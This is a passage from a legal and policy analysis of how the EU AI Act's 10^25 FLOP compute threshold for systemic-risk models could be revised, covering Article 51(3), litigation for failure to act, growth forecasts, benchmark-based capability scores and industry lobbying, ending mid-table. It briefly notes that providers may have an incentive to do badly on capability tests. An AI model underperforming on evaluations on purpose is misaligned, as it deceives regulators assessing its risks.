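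Their political argument was stronger than their use of Parliament v Council. The judges in that case annulled rules that officers had to follow, whereas the code is voluntary and cannot change what the Act requires. The comparison would become much closer if the Commission later approved the code by implementing act and gave it general validity across the EU, as Article 56 allows. The four risks specified in the final code still do not include fundamental rights or democracy as separate categories.

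The letter also bears indirectly on the threshold. The negotiators accused the drafters of confusing the criteria that bring a model into the systemic-risk tier with the risks that its provider must then assess. They defended the range of risks as part of what the legislature had agreed, and mentioned the FLOP figure only as one way a model can enter the tier. This fits the view that the threshold can be adjusted but the protection cannot. But they were not asked about a higher threshold, and a large enough increase would remove that protection for many models without changing the list of risks.

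### "Shall adopt … when necessary"

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" when necessary to keep them in line with the state of the art, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

The word "shall" means the Commission may not leave an outdated threshold in place merely because changing it would be inconvenient. But the duty arises only when a change is necessary, and the provision doesn't set a date or specify how outdated the threshold must be. The Commission therefore makes the initial judgement. Its discretion is limited by the stated purpose of keeping the threshold in line with the state of the art. For instance, the Commission would find it hard to justify a change meant only to reduce the AI Office's workload.

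The reference to paragraph 1 is harder to interpret, because that paragraph contains no numerical threshold to amend. It sets out only the two conditions for the tier, high-impact capabilities and designation. If "thresholds" included these conditions, the Commission could apparently rewrite them by delegated act, for example by limiting the tier to models that had already caused a serious incident. A court would be unlikely to accept this, since the conditions define the tier's purpose. Under a narrower reading, the reference would still have a use, because the Commission could add a benchmark score to paragraph 1 by delegated act and later amend that score as the technology changed.

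### Could a court force the Commission to act?

Under Article 265 TFEU, the EU courts can declare that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue.

Sweden won such a case in 2015. A regulation on biocides, which are products that kill or control harmful organisms, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013. These acts had to set scientific criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. The Commission published draft criteria but missed the deadline.

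*Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council of the European Union's lawyers, describes the exchange between Sweden and the Commission. Sweden raised the delay in October 2013, and the Commission answered in February 2014 that it would carry out an impact assessment and a public consultation. After a formal request to act, the Commission replied in May that the work was continuing. Sweden sued in July, with the support of Parliament, the Council and four other member states.

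According to the General Court of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015), the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to act by the deadline. Critics had called the draft criteria unscientific and warned of their effect on the market, but the court held that this did not affect the duty. The legislature had already balanced health, the environment and the market, and the Commission could not revisit that decision. The impact assessment did not excuse the delay either, because the regulation did not require one. The court also held that the Commission's replies had not defined its position in a way that ended its failure to act.

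Roger (2017), in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, considered the Commission's failure to adopt delegated acts obvious but still thought the court's reasoning mattered. Under that reasoning, which is also useful for the compute threshold, the Commission cannot avoid a duty to adopt delegated acts by pointing to controversy or unfinished studies.

Sweden only had to show that the Commission had missed a deadline. A government that wanted a new compute threshold would have to prove that a change had become necessary, because only then would the Commission have a duty to act. The Commission could answer that the current threshold, together with rebuttals and designations, still worked well enough. Because this is a complex technical judgement, a court would probably overrule it only for a manifest error. The Commission could also reply to the formal request by explaining why no change was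 needed, which would be harder to treat as inaction than its promise to Sweden of further work.

A claim would be more likely to succeed if the Commission itself had found that the threshold no longer reflected the state of the art but had then done nothing. That finding would meet the missing condition, and the words "shall adopt" would then oblige the Commission to act. Because there is no deadline, the Commission would still have a reasonable time to prepare the act, and the court would have to decide how long that was.

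The claimant would realistically have to be a member state, Parliament or the Council. A company can sue under Article 265 only when an institution has failed to adopt an act that would be addressed to the company or concern it in a similarly direct and individual way, and a general threshold does not meet that test. If the claimant won, the court would declare the failure to act unlawful but leave the choice of figure to the Commission. Sweden won such a case over the criteria for biocides in December 2015, and the Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, nearly four years after the original deadline.

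### What happens to a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a provider notifies the Commission in March 2026 of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and does not contest the model's classification. A delegated act then raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, effective 1 September 2027.

Until 31 August 2027, the provider must meet the upper-tier duties. From 1 September, the presumption of high-impact capabilities no longer applies to the model. Article 52 has no exit procedure for such a model, but the model entered the tier without a Commission decision and should not need one to leave. The Commission could remove any doubt with a transitional rule in the delegated act.

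However, the model does not automatically leave the tier when the presumption ends. Article 51(1), in the European Commission's text, contains no compute figure, and both of its conditions would still apply. If the model is far behind the leaders, it probably meets neither, and its provider keeps only the basic duties.

If the developer used its compute so efficiently that the model still matches the most advanced ones, however, the model has high-impact capabilities and remains in the tier under Article 51(1)(a). The main change is in the burden of proof, because the Commission would now have to show that the model met the definition, or designate it. A provider that stopped its safety work on 1 September only because its model was below the new threshold would be taking a considerable risk.

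The higher threshold would not normally excuse earlier breaches either. If the provider had never notified the Commission of its model, it would have broken the rule in force in 2026, and the Commission could still pursue that breach unless the delegated act applied retroactively.

The change would also affect companies that modify an upper-tier model but cannot find out or estimate its training compute. Their limit, a third of the threshold, would rise from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the Commission kept that fraction in its guidelines. Such a company could then modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, use more compute than the original training took, and still not count as the provider of the result. The Commission could prevent this by revising the guidelines at the same time, without a second delegated act.

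## What it means for the threshold to reflect the state of the art

Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that may put the compute threshold out of line with the state of the art, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It gives no formula for converting them into a new threshold, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes, and it leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall.

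Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it has to rise, because developers put more compute into their largest models every year. But better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, so a threshold meant to mark a fixed level has to fall. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues ask regulators, as an open question, whether they want an early look at what is coming or want to cover every model that reaches a particular level.

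Suppose that a model's abilities depend on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer needs a third of the compute for the same result, so a threshold for a fixed level of ability has to fall to a third of its previous value. By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run depends only on the size of that run. If all developers have the same algorithms, greater efficiency improves the largest model and the model at the threshold equally, so the model at the threshold still has a tenth of the largest model's effective compute.

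More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations a model needs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million in early 2024, as Clark estimated, two years of such gains bring the price down to about $4.5 million. More companies, including smaller ones, can then afford to cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The two examples in Article 51(3) are therefore reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, at least for someone who wants to hold both ability and cost constant.

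### Which aim the Act supports

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold as those models improve. If the Commission lowered the threshold far enough to cover every new model with GPT-4's abilities, the presumption that these models have high-impact capabilities would be false for most of them.

Recital 111 is more ambiguous. It repeats the definition but adds that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Risk depends on what a model can do, not only on how it ranks against other models. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. The recital also mentions algorithmic improvements, which matter most to a regulator who wants the threshold to correspond to a fixed level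 of ability.

The definition should prevail, because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Article 3(65) also ties systemic risk itself to high-impact capabilities. The Act therefore has no good way to target a fixed level of danger. Once ordinary models have a harmful capability, it is no longer specific to the frontier, and the upper tier may stop covering it. Whether that is a serious defect depends partly on how well society has adapted by then. Erben and colleagues point out that a risky model may become less risky if people have built defences, some of them with the help of other AI models.

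Even so, Article 3(64) leaves the Commission considerable discretion, because it does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced". The threshold belongs close to the largest training run if the phrase covers three models, but well below it if the phrase covers twenty.

### Three years of growth in opposite directions

The negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. Since 2020, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, whose 90% interval runs from four to six. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same central figure and puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at roughly two to six times a year. With growth of five and efficiency gains of three as working rates, the threshold at the end of 2026 would be:

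| Aim | Calculation | Result | Result with the slowest and fastest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the largest training runs | 10^25 × 5^3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Mark the ability that 10^25 FLOP produced in 2023 | 10^25 ÷ 3^3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^24 |

The two central results differ by a factor of 3,375. Even if both rates are at the slow end of their ranges, the results still differ by a factor of about 500, so the Commission would have to choose between the aims even with better measurements. The lower figure would also nearly merge the two tiers, since the indicator for general-purpose models is 10^23.

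Leaving the threshold at 10^25 FLOP serves neither aim. At these rates, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 gets a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, more than anyone had used at that time. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more models at the 2023 level of ability. It also covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier, because the largest training runs have grown 125-fold over the same period.

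#### How reliable the growth rate is

The fivefold rate is an average over several years, and the recent trend is unclear. In December 2023 the largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At five times a year, that would have grown to about 6.4 × 10^26 by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, which is close to the trend. But in 2026 Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run.

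Developers may have trained larger models since without publishing the figures, or they may have paused scaling up. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from six months earlier, although it was the better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes two temporary causes for the slowdown: companies had to wait for new data centres, and they found more efficient ways than larger pre-training runs to turn compute into performance. Researchers at Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but Epoch's list of models above the threshold ends in mid-2025 and has no estimate for it.

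Whether the Commission relies on the trend or on known training runs matters for the threshold. When the negotiators chose 10^25, it was a fifth of Gemini Ultra's compute. A fifth of Grok 4's compute is 10^26, and applying the same ratio to the trend gives a threshold thirteen times higher. If the Commission relied on the trend, it could set the threshold above every publicly known training run, but if it relied on known runs, the threshold could be a year or more behind the state of the art.

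#### How reliable the efficiency rate is

The efficiency rate is even less certain. The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. The same paper cites a rate of 3.2 times a year for the fall in the cost of *running* models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The similarity between the two rates is encouraging, but the second also has a wide interval, from 1.5 to 6.8, and running a model is a different task from training one.

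A single yearly rate may be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations and found that their benefits depend heavily on scale. Ho and others' rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times over ten years, but for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period could be as little as 20 times. At the scale of 2023, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more data.

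Developers had made both changes by 2023. Projecting a threefold annual gain from then on assumes that they have since found other improvements of similar value. They may have, but the older data cannot establish it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimated how much models improved at a fixed amount of training compute. Its estimates ran from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its own capability scale, a sixteenfold range.

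Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could fund its own experiments, in which researchers remove one technique at a time, retrain the model and measure the difference. These experiments are prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason not to rely on small-scale ones alone. This is a practical reason to favour the rising threshold, which the Commission can set without knowing the efficiency rate.

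### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute, from about a dozen developers. It lists another 22 that are probably below that level but might not be. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 would be a third. Since the list ends in mid-2025, the 2026 totals must be higher.

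It is hard to tell whether many of these models exceed the threshold. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found a typical error of a factor of 2.2. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which put the model above the threshold when it was actually below. Six models on the list have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less. The Commission should have better figures from providers' notifications, but outsiders who want to judge whether the threshold is out of date depend on estimates like these.

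#### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds up to 2028. They fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models, and it works in five steps:

1. The total compute for AI work grows by about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
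2. Developers use 40% of that total to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research and other uses.
3. The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
4. The remaining compute follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023, in which each tenfold larger class of models received roughly ten times as much compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra took about 90% of the total.
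5. A computer draws random models in each size class until the compute runs out, then counts those above each threshold. It repeats this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

The table gives the median of those runs, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, all models to date | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
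| Above 10^26, all models to date | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27, all models to date | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above any fixed threshold rises each year, and by a growing amount. A threshold set relative to the largest training run captures about 15 new models a year. The difference looks larger than it is because the last row counts only each year's new models, while the other rows count all models to date. Still, the medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, around three times as many as the relative threshold would capture.

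Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every real count of models fell inside its 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than they claim, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and some of the intervals are wide. The 2023 interval for models above 10^23 FLOP, for example, ran from 36 to 128. Better evidence is that the method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch had found 24, though they had given it the real size of that year's largest model.

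Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar projection for the higher figure. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 if investment disappoints, 80 if it booms) and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts are only partly independent, since both extrapolate from the same database.

Both forecasts count a different set of models from the one the AI Office will have to supervise. They include Chinese models, some of which never reach the EU market. They also miss some models that cross the threshold, because the database includes only those that are famous, costly, widely used or otherwise notable. The forecasts are most useful for showing how fast a fixed threshold loses its selectivity. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either raise the threshold over time or cope with a large number of models.

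### The Joint Research Centre studies' proposals for adjustment

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only to identify frontier models, roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced, and not to track a fixed level of ability. They would raise the threshold to 10^26, because the current one captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The regulator would then review the threshold twice a year with technical experts, considering how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and what is known about algorithmic efficiency.

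This fits Article 3(64) well, but one of their reasons, that the regulator has the staff to assess only a limited number of models, fits Article 51(3) badly. The Commission could make the better argument that if 77 models exceed the threshold, it no longer singles out the most advanced ones.

In Kumar and Manning's median projections, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would capture 7 models at the end of 2025, 24 at the end of 2026 and 81 at the end of 2028. The count would therefore go from below Erben and colleagues' target of 10 to 20 models to above it in about a year. Old models leaving the market slow the growth somewhat, but the Commission would soon need to raise the threshold again.

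Even with twice-yearly reviews, the Commission could not change the threshold twice a year, because a delegated act can easily take nine months from first draft to effect. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, it grows by a factor of 3.3 in that time. The Commission would have to set the threshold for the frontier it expects when the act takes effect.

Erben and colleagues also describe a threshold that adjusts itself, for instance by staying a factor of ten below the largest known training run. To keep the threshold from changing in the middle of a project, the regulator could fix the reference training run for a set period. Kumar and Manning give the example of three months, during which the rule would cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest model that existed at the start.

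The main difficulty is the word "known". A provider can work out its own position against a fixed threshold, but for a relative one it also needs a figure that a competitor may regard as a trade secret, so the Commission would have to publish a reference value and defend it. One company's enormous run could also raise the threshold enough to release all its rivals from their duties, even if the run produced a disappointing model. Erben and colleagues' alternative, the general growth trend of frontier models, would be steadier but could stop matching actual models during a pause like that of 2025.

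A ranking would avoid the second problem, because a single huge run would displace only one other model. Epoch AI's database already uses a ranking, defining a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute at release. The label also stays with the model, so nobody has to reclassify it when rivals move ahead. But a provider would find its rank even harder to predict before training than its distance from the leader.

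Any automatic rule raises a legal doubt, because Parliament and the Council would have one chance to object to the formula, and the threshold would then change indefinitely without them. The Commission could reduce that risk by using the formula as an internal guide and adopting each new threshold in a separate delegated act.

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Jaime Sevilla, one of the four people who wrote the compute study, directs Epoch AI, whose database supplies nearly all the counts and growth rates. Another, Lennart Heim, had already written one of the main defences of compute thresholds. That is no reason to doubt their figures, but it means that their publications do not independently confirm each other.

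### A capability score from benchmarks

In a second study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring capabilities directly, by combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a reference model. Their examples of suitable benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

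The weights come from principal components analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. In a simplified form, the calculation has four steps:

1. Test a large group of models on every benchmark.
2. Put the results on a common scale. For each benchmark, subtract the group's average from a model's result and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average.
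3. Find the weights that make the weighted totals differ as much as possible between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Models that are good at one test tend to be good at the others, so a single total usually captures most of the differences.
4. Calculate the total for the new model and for the reference model. If the new model's total is at least as high, it has high-impact capabilities.

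Here is an example with invented numbers. If all four benchmarks are equally closely related to one another, each gets a weight of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Average | Standard deviation | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60 | 15 | 75 (scaled: 1.0) | 78 (1.2) |
| GPQA Diamond | 45 | 15 | 60 (1.0) | 66 (1.4) |
| MATH level 5 | 50 | 25 | 75 (1.0) | 70 (0.8) |
| HumanEval | 80 | 10 | 90 (1.0) | 88 (0.8) |
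| **Weighted total** | | | **2.0** | **2.1** |

The new model is worse at mathematics and programming but better at science and general knowledge, and it narrowly exceeds the reference overall. The score thus provides a method for weighing strengths against weaknesses, which Article 3(64) does not. A provider could use it to rebut the presumption as easily as the Commission could use it to support a designation.

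Choosing the reference model is a policy decision, which Hobbhahn and colleagues leave to the enforcement authority. In making it, the authority again has to choose between the two aims. Keeping the same reference for years would tie the score to a fixed level of ability, while picking a new one whenever the frontier moves would tie it to the leading models of the time.

#### What happens when models reach the top of the scale

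Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer tell them apart. HumanEval was close to that point in 2024, when leading models solved about nine in ten of its problems. In the example, perfect results on all four tests give a total of 5.2, so no model can score higher. Suppose a leading model scores 4.4 and one from the previous generation scores 4.1. A few badly worded questions could account for that difference, even if the newer model is far better at work the tests do not cover.

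A saturated test can still show whether a model exceeds a fixed level of ability. But it cannot reliably show how a model compares with the frontier, because the newest models score almost the same as the previous generation. Article 3(64) requires that comparison, so saturation is a serious problem for the legal use of the score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the benchmarks every six months, with a group of experts from several disciplines overseeing the choice. But a total of 2.1 on the old set can't be compared with a total on the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on one common scale, using models tested on several benchmarks to link them. The authority could then replace HumanEval with a harder benchmark without having to build a new scale.

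The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows how imprecise such a score can be. Epoch AI gives Grok 4 a score of 147.4, with an interval from 144.6 to 150.0. OpenAI's o3 has 146.8 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 146.4, with similar intervals. If the Commission set the threshold at 147, only Grok 4 would be in the upper tier, even though the three scores differ by far less than their uncertainty. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year, so Grok 4's interval spans four to five months of progress. Compute estimates also have large errors, but a developer can reduce them by keeping good records.

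The score has two other weaknesses. It measures general ability, so it could miss a model that leads in only one dangerous field, and providers have an incentive to do badly on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against deliberate underperformance, which would probably have to involve testing by the AI Office itself. The score is therefore better suited to checking finished models than to replacing the compute threshold.

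### Whether compute is still a good enough proxy

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer prediction errors when trained with more compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, both through misuse and because more people come to depend on them. Each step in this argument is weaker than the one before, and they accept that compute is a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

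Their case depends more on practical advantages. A developer can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training begins. Outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle check the figure without seeing the model. More compute also costs more, so a compute threshold mostly spares small companies. Other measures, including tested capabilities and direct estimates of risk, are better proxies but harder to obtain, and most are unavailable until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as an initial filter for where to look, and evaluations to determine what a provider must do about the risks.

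Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that they are shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view as follows. The relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, more compute does not always mean more risk, and much of a model's ability comes from how people use it after training.

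Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but neglects the limited role of thresholds in existing laws. A threshold used as a filter can capture some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, as long as other procedures catch the mistakes. They also expect efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which gives regulators time to react. Their reply is convincing against the claim that compute is useless, but it is a much weaker defense of any particular number because even gradual changes add up. Three years at the rates above were enough to leave 10^25 far from both possible aims.

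Computation at the time of use is a harder problem. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, and more computation at that stage can improve their answers without adding to the training total. Erben and colleagues say that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened as a result. Epoch AI stopped inferring training compute from benchmark scores for these models because the old relationship might not hold for them. It believes that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o4-mini, were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, yet o4-mini is clearly better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

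For Ansari, such developments make the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is partly fair, but a presumption only needs compute to *predict* capability reasonably well. The leading reasoning models also seem to have been large. Epoch places o1 and o3 above the threshold, partly because OpenAI probably built them on models at least as capable as GPT-4o. Ansari still keeps training compute as a first screen and wants additional rules for the stage when people use the models. A series of models that matched the leaders with a small fraction of their training compute would undermine this screen. Comparing new models with GPT-4 cannot show that this has happened, because they need to be compared with the best models of the same date.

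In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) object on a different ground, that a law should not favour one technical design over another. A rule that counts only training compute treats two equally risky models differently if one came from a large training run and the other is smaller and specialised. They doubt that training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating risk, and recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in the rules, were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

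The objection is sound, but it applies to the alternatives too. A threshold based on benchmark scores is more lenient towards models whose strengths the tests do not measure, and one based on user numbers is more lenient towards models sold to a few large customers. A FLOP threshold at least applies equally to all chips and network designs.

The EU also relies on compute for more than Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds supports. In their scheme, exceeding the threshold leads mainly to notification and closer scrutiny. They accept precautionary duties too, if the regulator can lift them when they prove unnecessary. The AI Act imposes all the systemic-risk duties at once and has no express provision for releasing models that have since fallen behind the state of the art, so the practical way to release most of them is to raise the threshold.

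## Requests to change the threshold and the Commission's response

In December 2023, before the Act was in force, Hacker asked the Commission to lower the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP. From January 2025, most requests to revise the threshold came from those who thought it covered, or would soon cover, too many models. They included two governments, Microsoft and the experts who drafted the code of practice's safety chapter. The Commission planned a review, but in late November 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP.

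This history relies on reporting by MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, for a French government paper of January 2025 and a Commission list of priorities from February 2026. Neither document seems to have been published. The original texts of Microsoft's submission and the drafters' statement are available.

### France and Germany

In a paper dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the systemic-risk tier's threshold, reference criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties on model providers would begin. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported the request in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, using a copy of the paper that MLex had obtained.

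France wrote the paper as its contribution to a package for simplifying EU law. It wanted a "legislative pause", in which the EU would pass fewer new laws and help companies apply existing ones. A delegated act suited that aim because it could change the threshold without reopening the AI Act. France gave the Commission 194 days, a little over six months, which was ambitious but possible because a delegated act takes about six months if neither Parliament nor the Council extends the objection period.

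Bertuzzi and Comte do not report what threshold France wanted, or whether it wanted a higher one. In a later MLex article, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The French company most likely to benefit was Mistral AI, which the economy ministry was trying to promote and whose newest model Clark had placed above the threshold in 2024.

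Relief for European firms is a weak legal basis for a delegated act, since Article 51(3) ties the threshold to the state of the art and does not mention the cost of compliance. The Commission would have to show that the technology had advanced. It also could not limit the relief to European firms, because a higher threshold would equally benefit American or Chinese developers using the same amount of training compute.

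### Microsoft's request for 10^26

In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025. The entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent the submission to the federal economy ministry on 23 June 2025, 40 days before that date. The Commission could have met the date only with an almost finished draft and an early promise from both Parliament and the Council not to object.

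Microsoft argued that the 10^25 FLOP threshold had become too blunt and covered less capable models than the legislature had intended. It also conceded that compute thresholds can miss large performance gains that developers achieve with relatively little compute. A higher threshold would miss more of these gains.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also have removed the presumption from nearly every model on the market at the time. By Epoch AI's estimates, only xAI's two largest models and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 had used more compute than that by July 2025. The other leading models could have stayed in the systemic-risk tier because of their capabilities, but the Commission would have had to prove those capabilities for each model. Microsoft, which trains its own models and has invested heavily in OpenAI, would have benefited.

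Microsoft's second main request was for a capability-based alternative to compute. It was responding to the Commission's draft guidelines, so it was referring chiefly to the compute figures in them, which help determine whether a model is general-purpose and when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. Microsoft considered capability tests the best measure in the long run, but it wanted them to be optional for the time being because benchmarks saturate and go out of date, and nobody had standardised them.

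An optional capability test lets the provider choose the more favorable measure. A company with a large but mediocre model would choose the capability test, and a company with a small but highly capable one would choose compute. Both would avoid the stricter rules, even though critics of compute thresholds worry most about small, capable models.

Microsoft's submission shows what such a test might look like in practice. The third draft of the code of practice let a provider skip a new round of safety work on a "safely derived" model, meaning one made from a model that had already been through the process. One condition was that the derived model scored no higher than the original on any leading test of general capabilities. Microsoft wanted it to be enough that the model scored no higher in a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six:

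- general reasoning;
- science and mathematics;
- understanding of images and space;
- reasoning over long inputs;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- advanced software engineering.

A developer could then improve a model in two of the six and still use the exemption. If those two were autonomy and software engineering, the improvements would be in the areas closest to two of the code's four specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence. The benchmark condition would not rule out the exemption in that case, though the draft's other conditions, such as the absence of new risk scenarios, might.

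Two more of Microsoft's requests concerned how compute is counted. The draft guidelines would have classified a modified model by the combined compute of the original and the modification. A small firm that added 2 × 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 would have brought the total to 1.01 × 10^25 and become the provider of a model with systemic risk after contributing 2% of the compute. Microsoft warned that companies might avoid small safety improvements for this reason. Under the one-third rule in the final guidelines, a modification of that size does not make the firm a provider.

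Microsoft asked the Commission to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, arguing that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the part they keep. The Commission did not accept this request, and its final guidelines also count the compute used to generate discarded samples. This rule is strict, but it spares developers from having to separate the compute for the samples they keep from the rest.

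In July 2025, 46 technology executives from other companies asked for a two-year pause in the duties on general-purpose models, which would have made the threshold irrelevant during that period.

### The drafters of the safety chapter

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the work on the code's safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, published a statement with the final code on 10 July 2025. They wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to the duties, and that they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the chapter, reproduces the statement.

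Their assumption followed from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It also shaped what they asked of companies. A signatory must write a safety framework and confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must also arrange outside evaluations and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on their severity. A company like Google can do this work far more easily than a firm of 50 people, although the code allows small and medium-sized firms to comply in simpler ways.

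The drafters thought that 10^25 might have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but that it "may soon fail" to pick out the most advanced ones. They were right to describe this as a future problem. The models that Epoch AI had listed above the threshold by mid-2025 came from about a dozen developers, still between 5 and 15. The drafters cited a forecast of hundreds of models as their reason for concern. Because one provider can have many models, some derived from others, the number of companies under supervision should grow more slowly than the number of models.

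They proposed four remedies, which differ in what the Commission would have to do and in how much they would help a provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP but well behind the leading models.

| Remedy | What the Commission would need | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Update the threshold | A delegated act | The presumption ends if the model is below the new figure |
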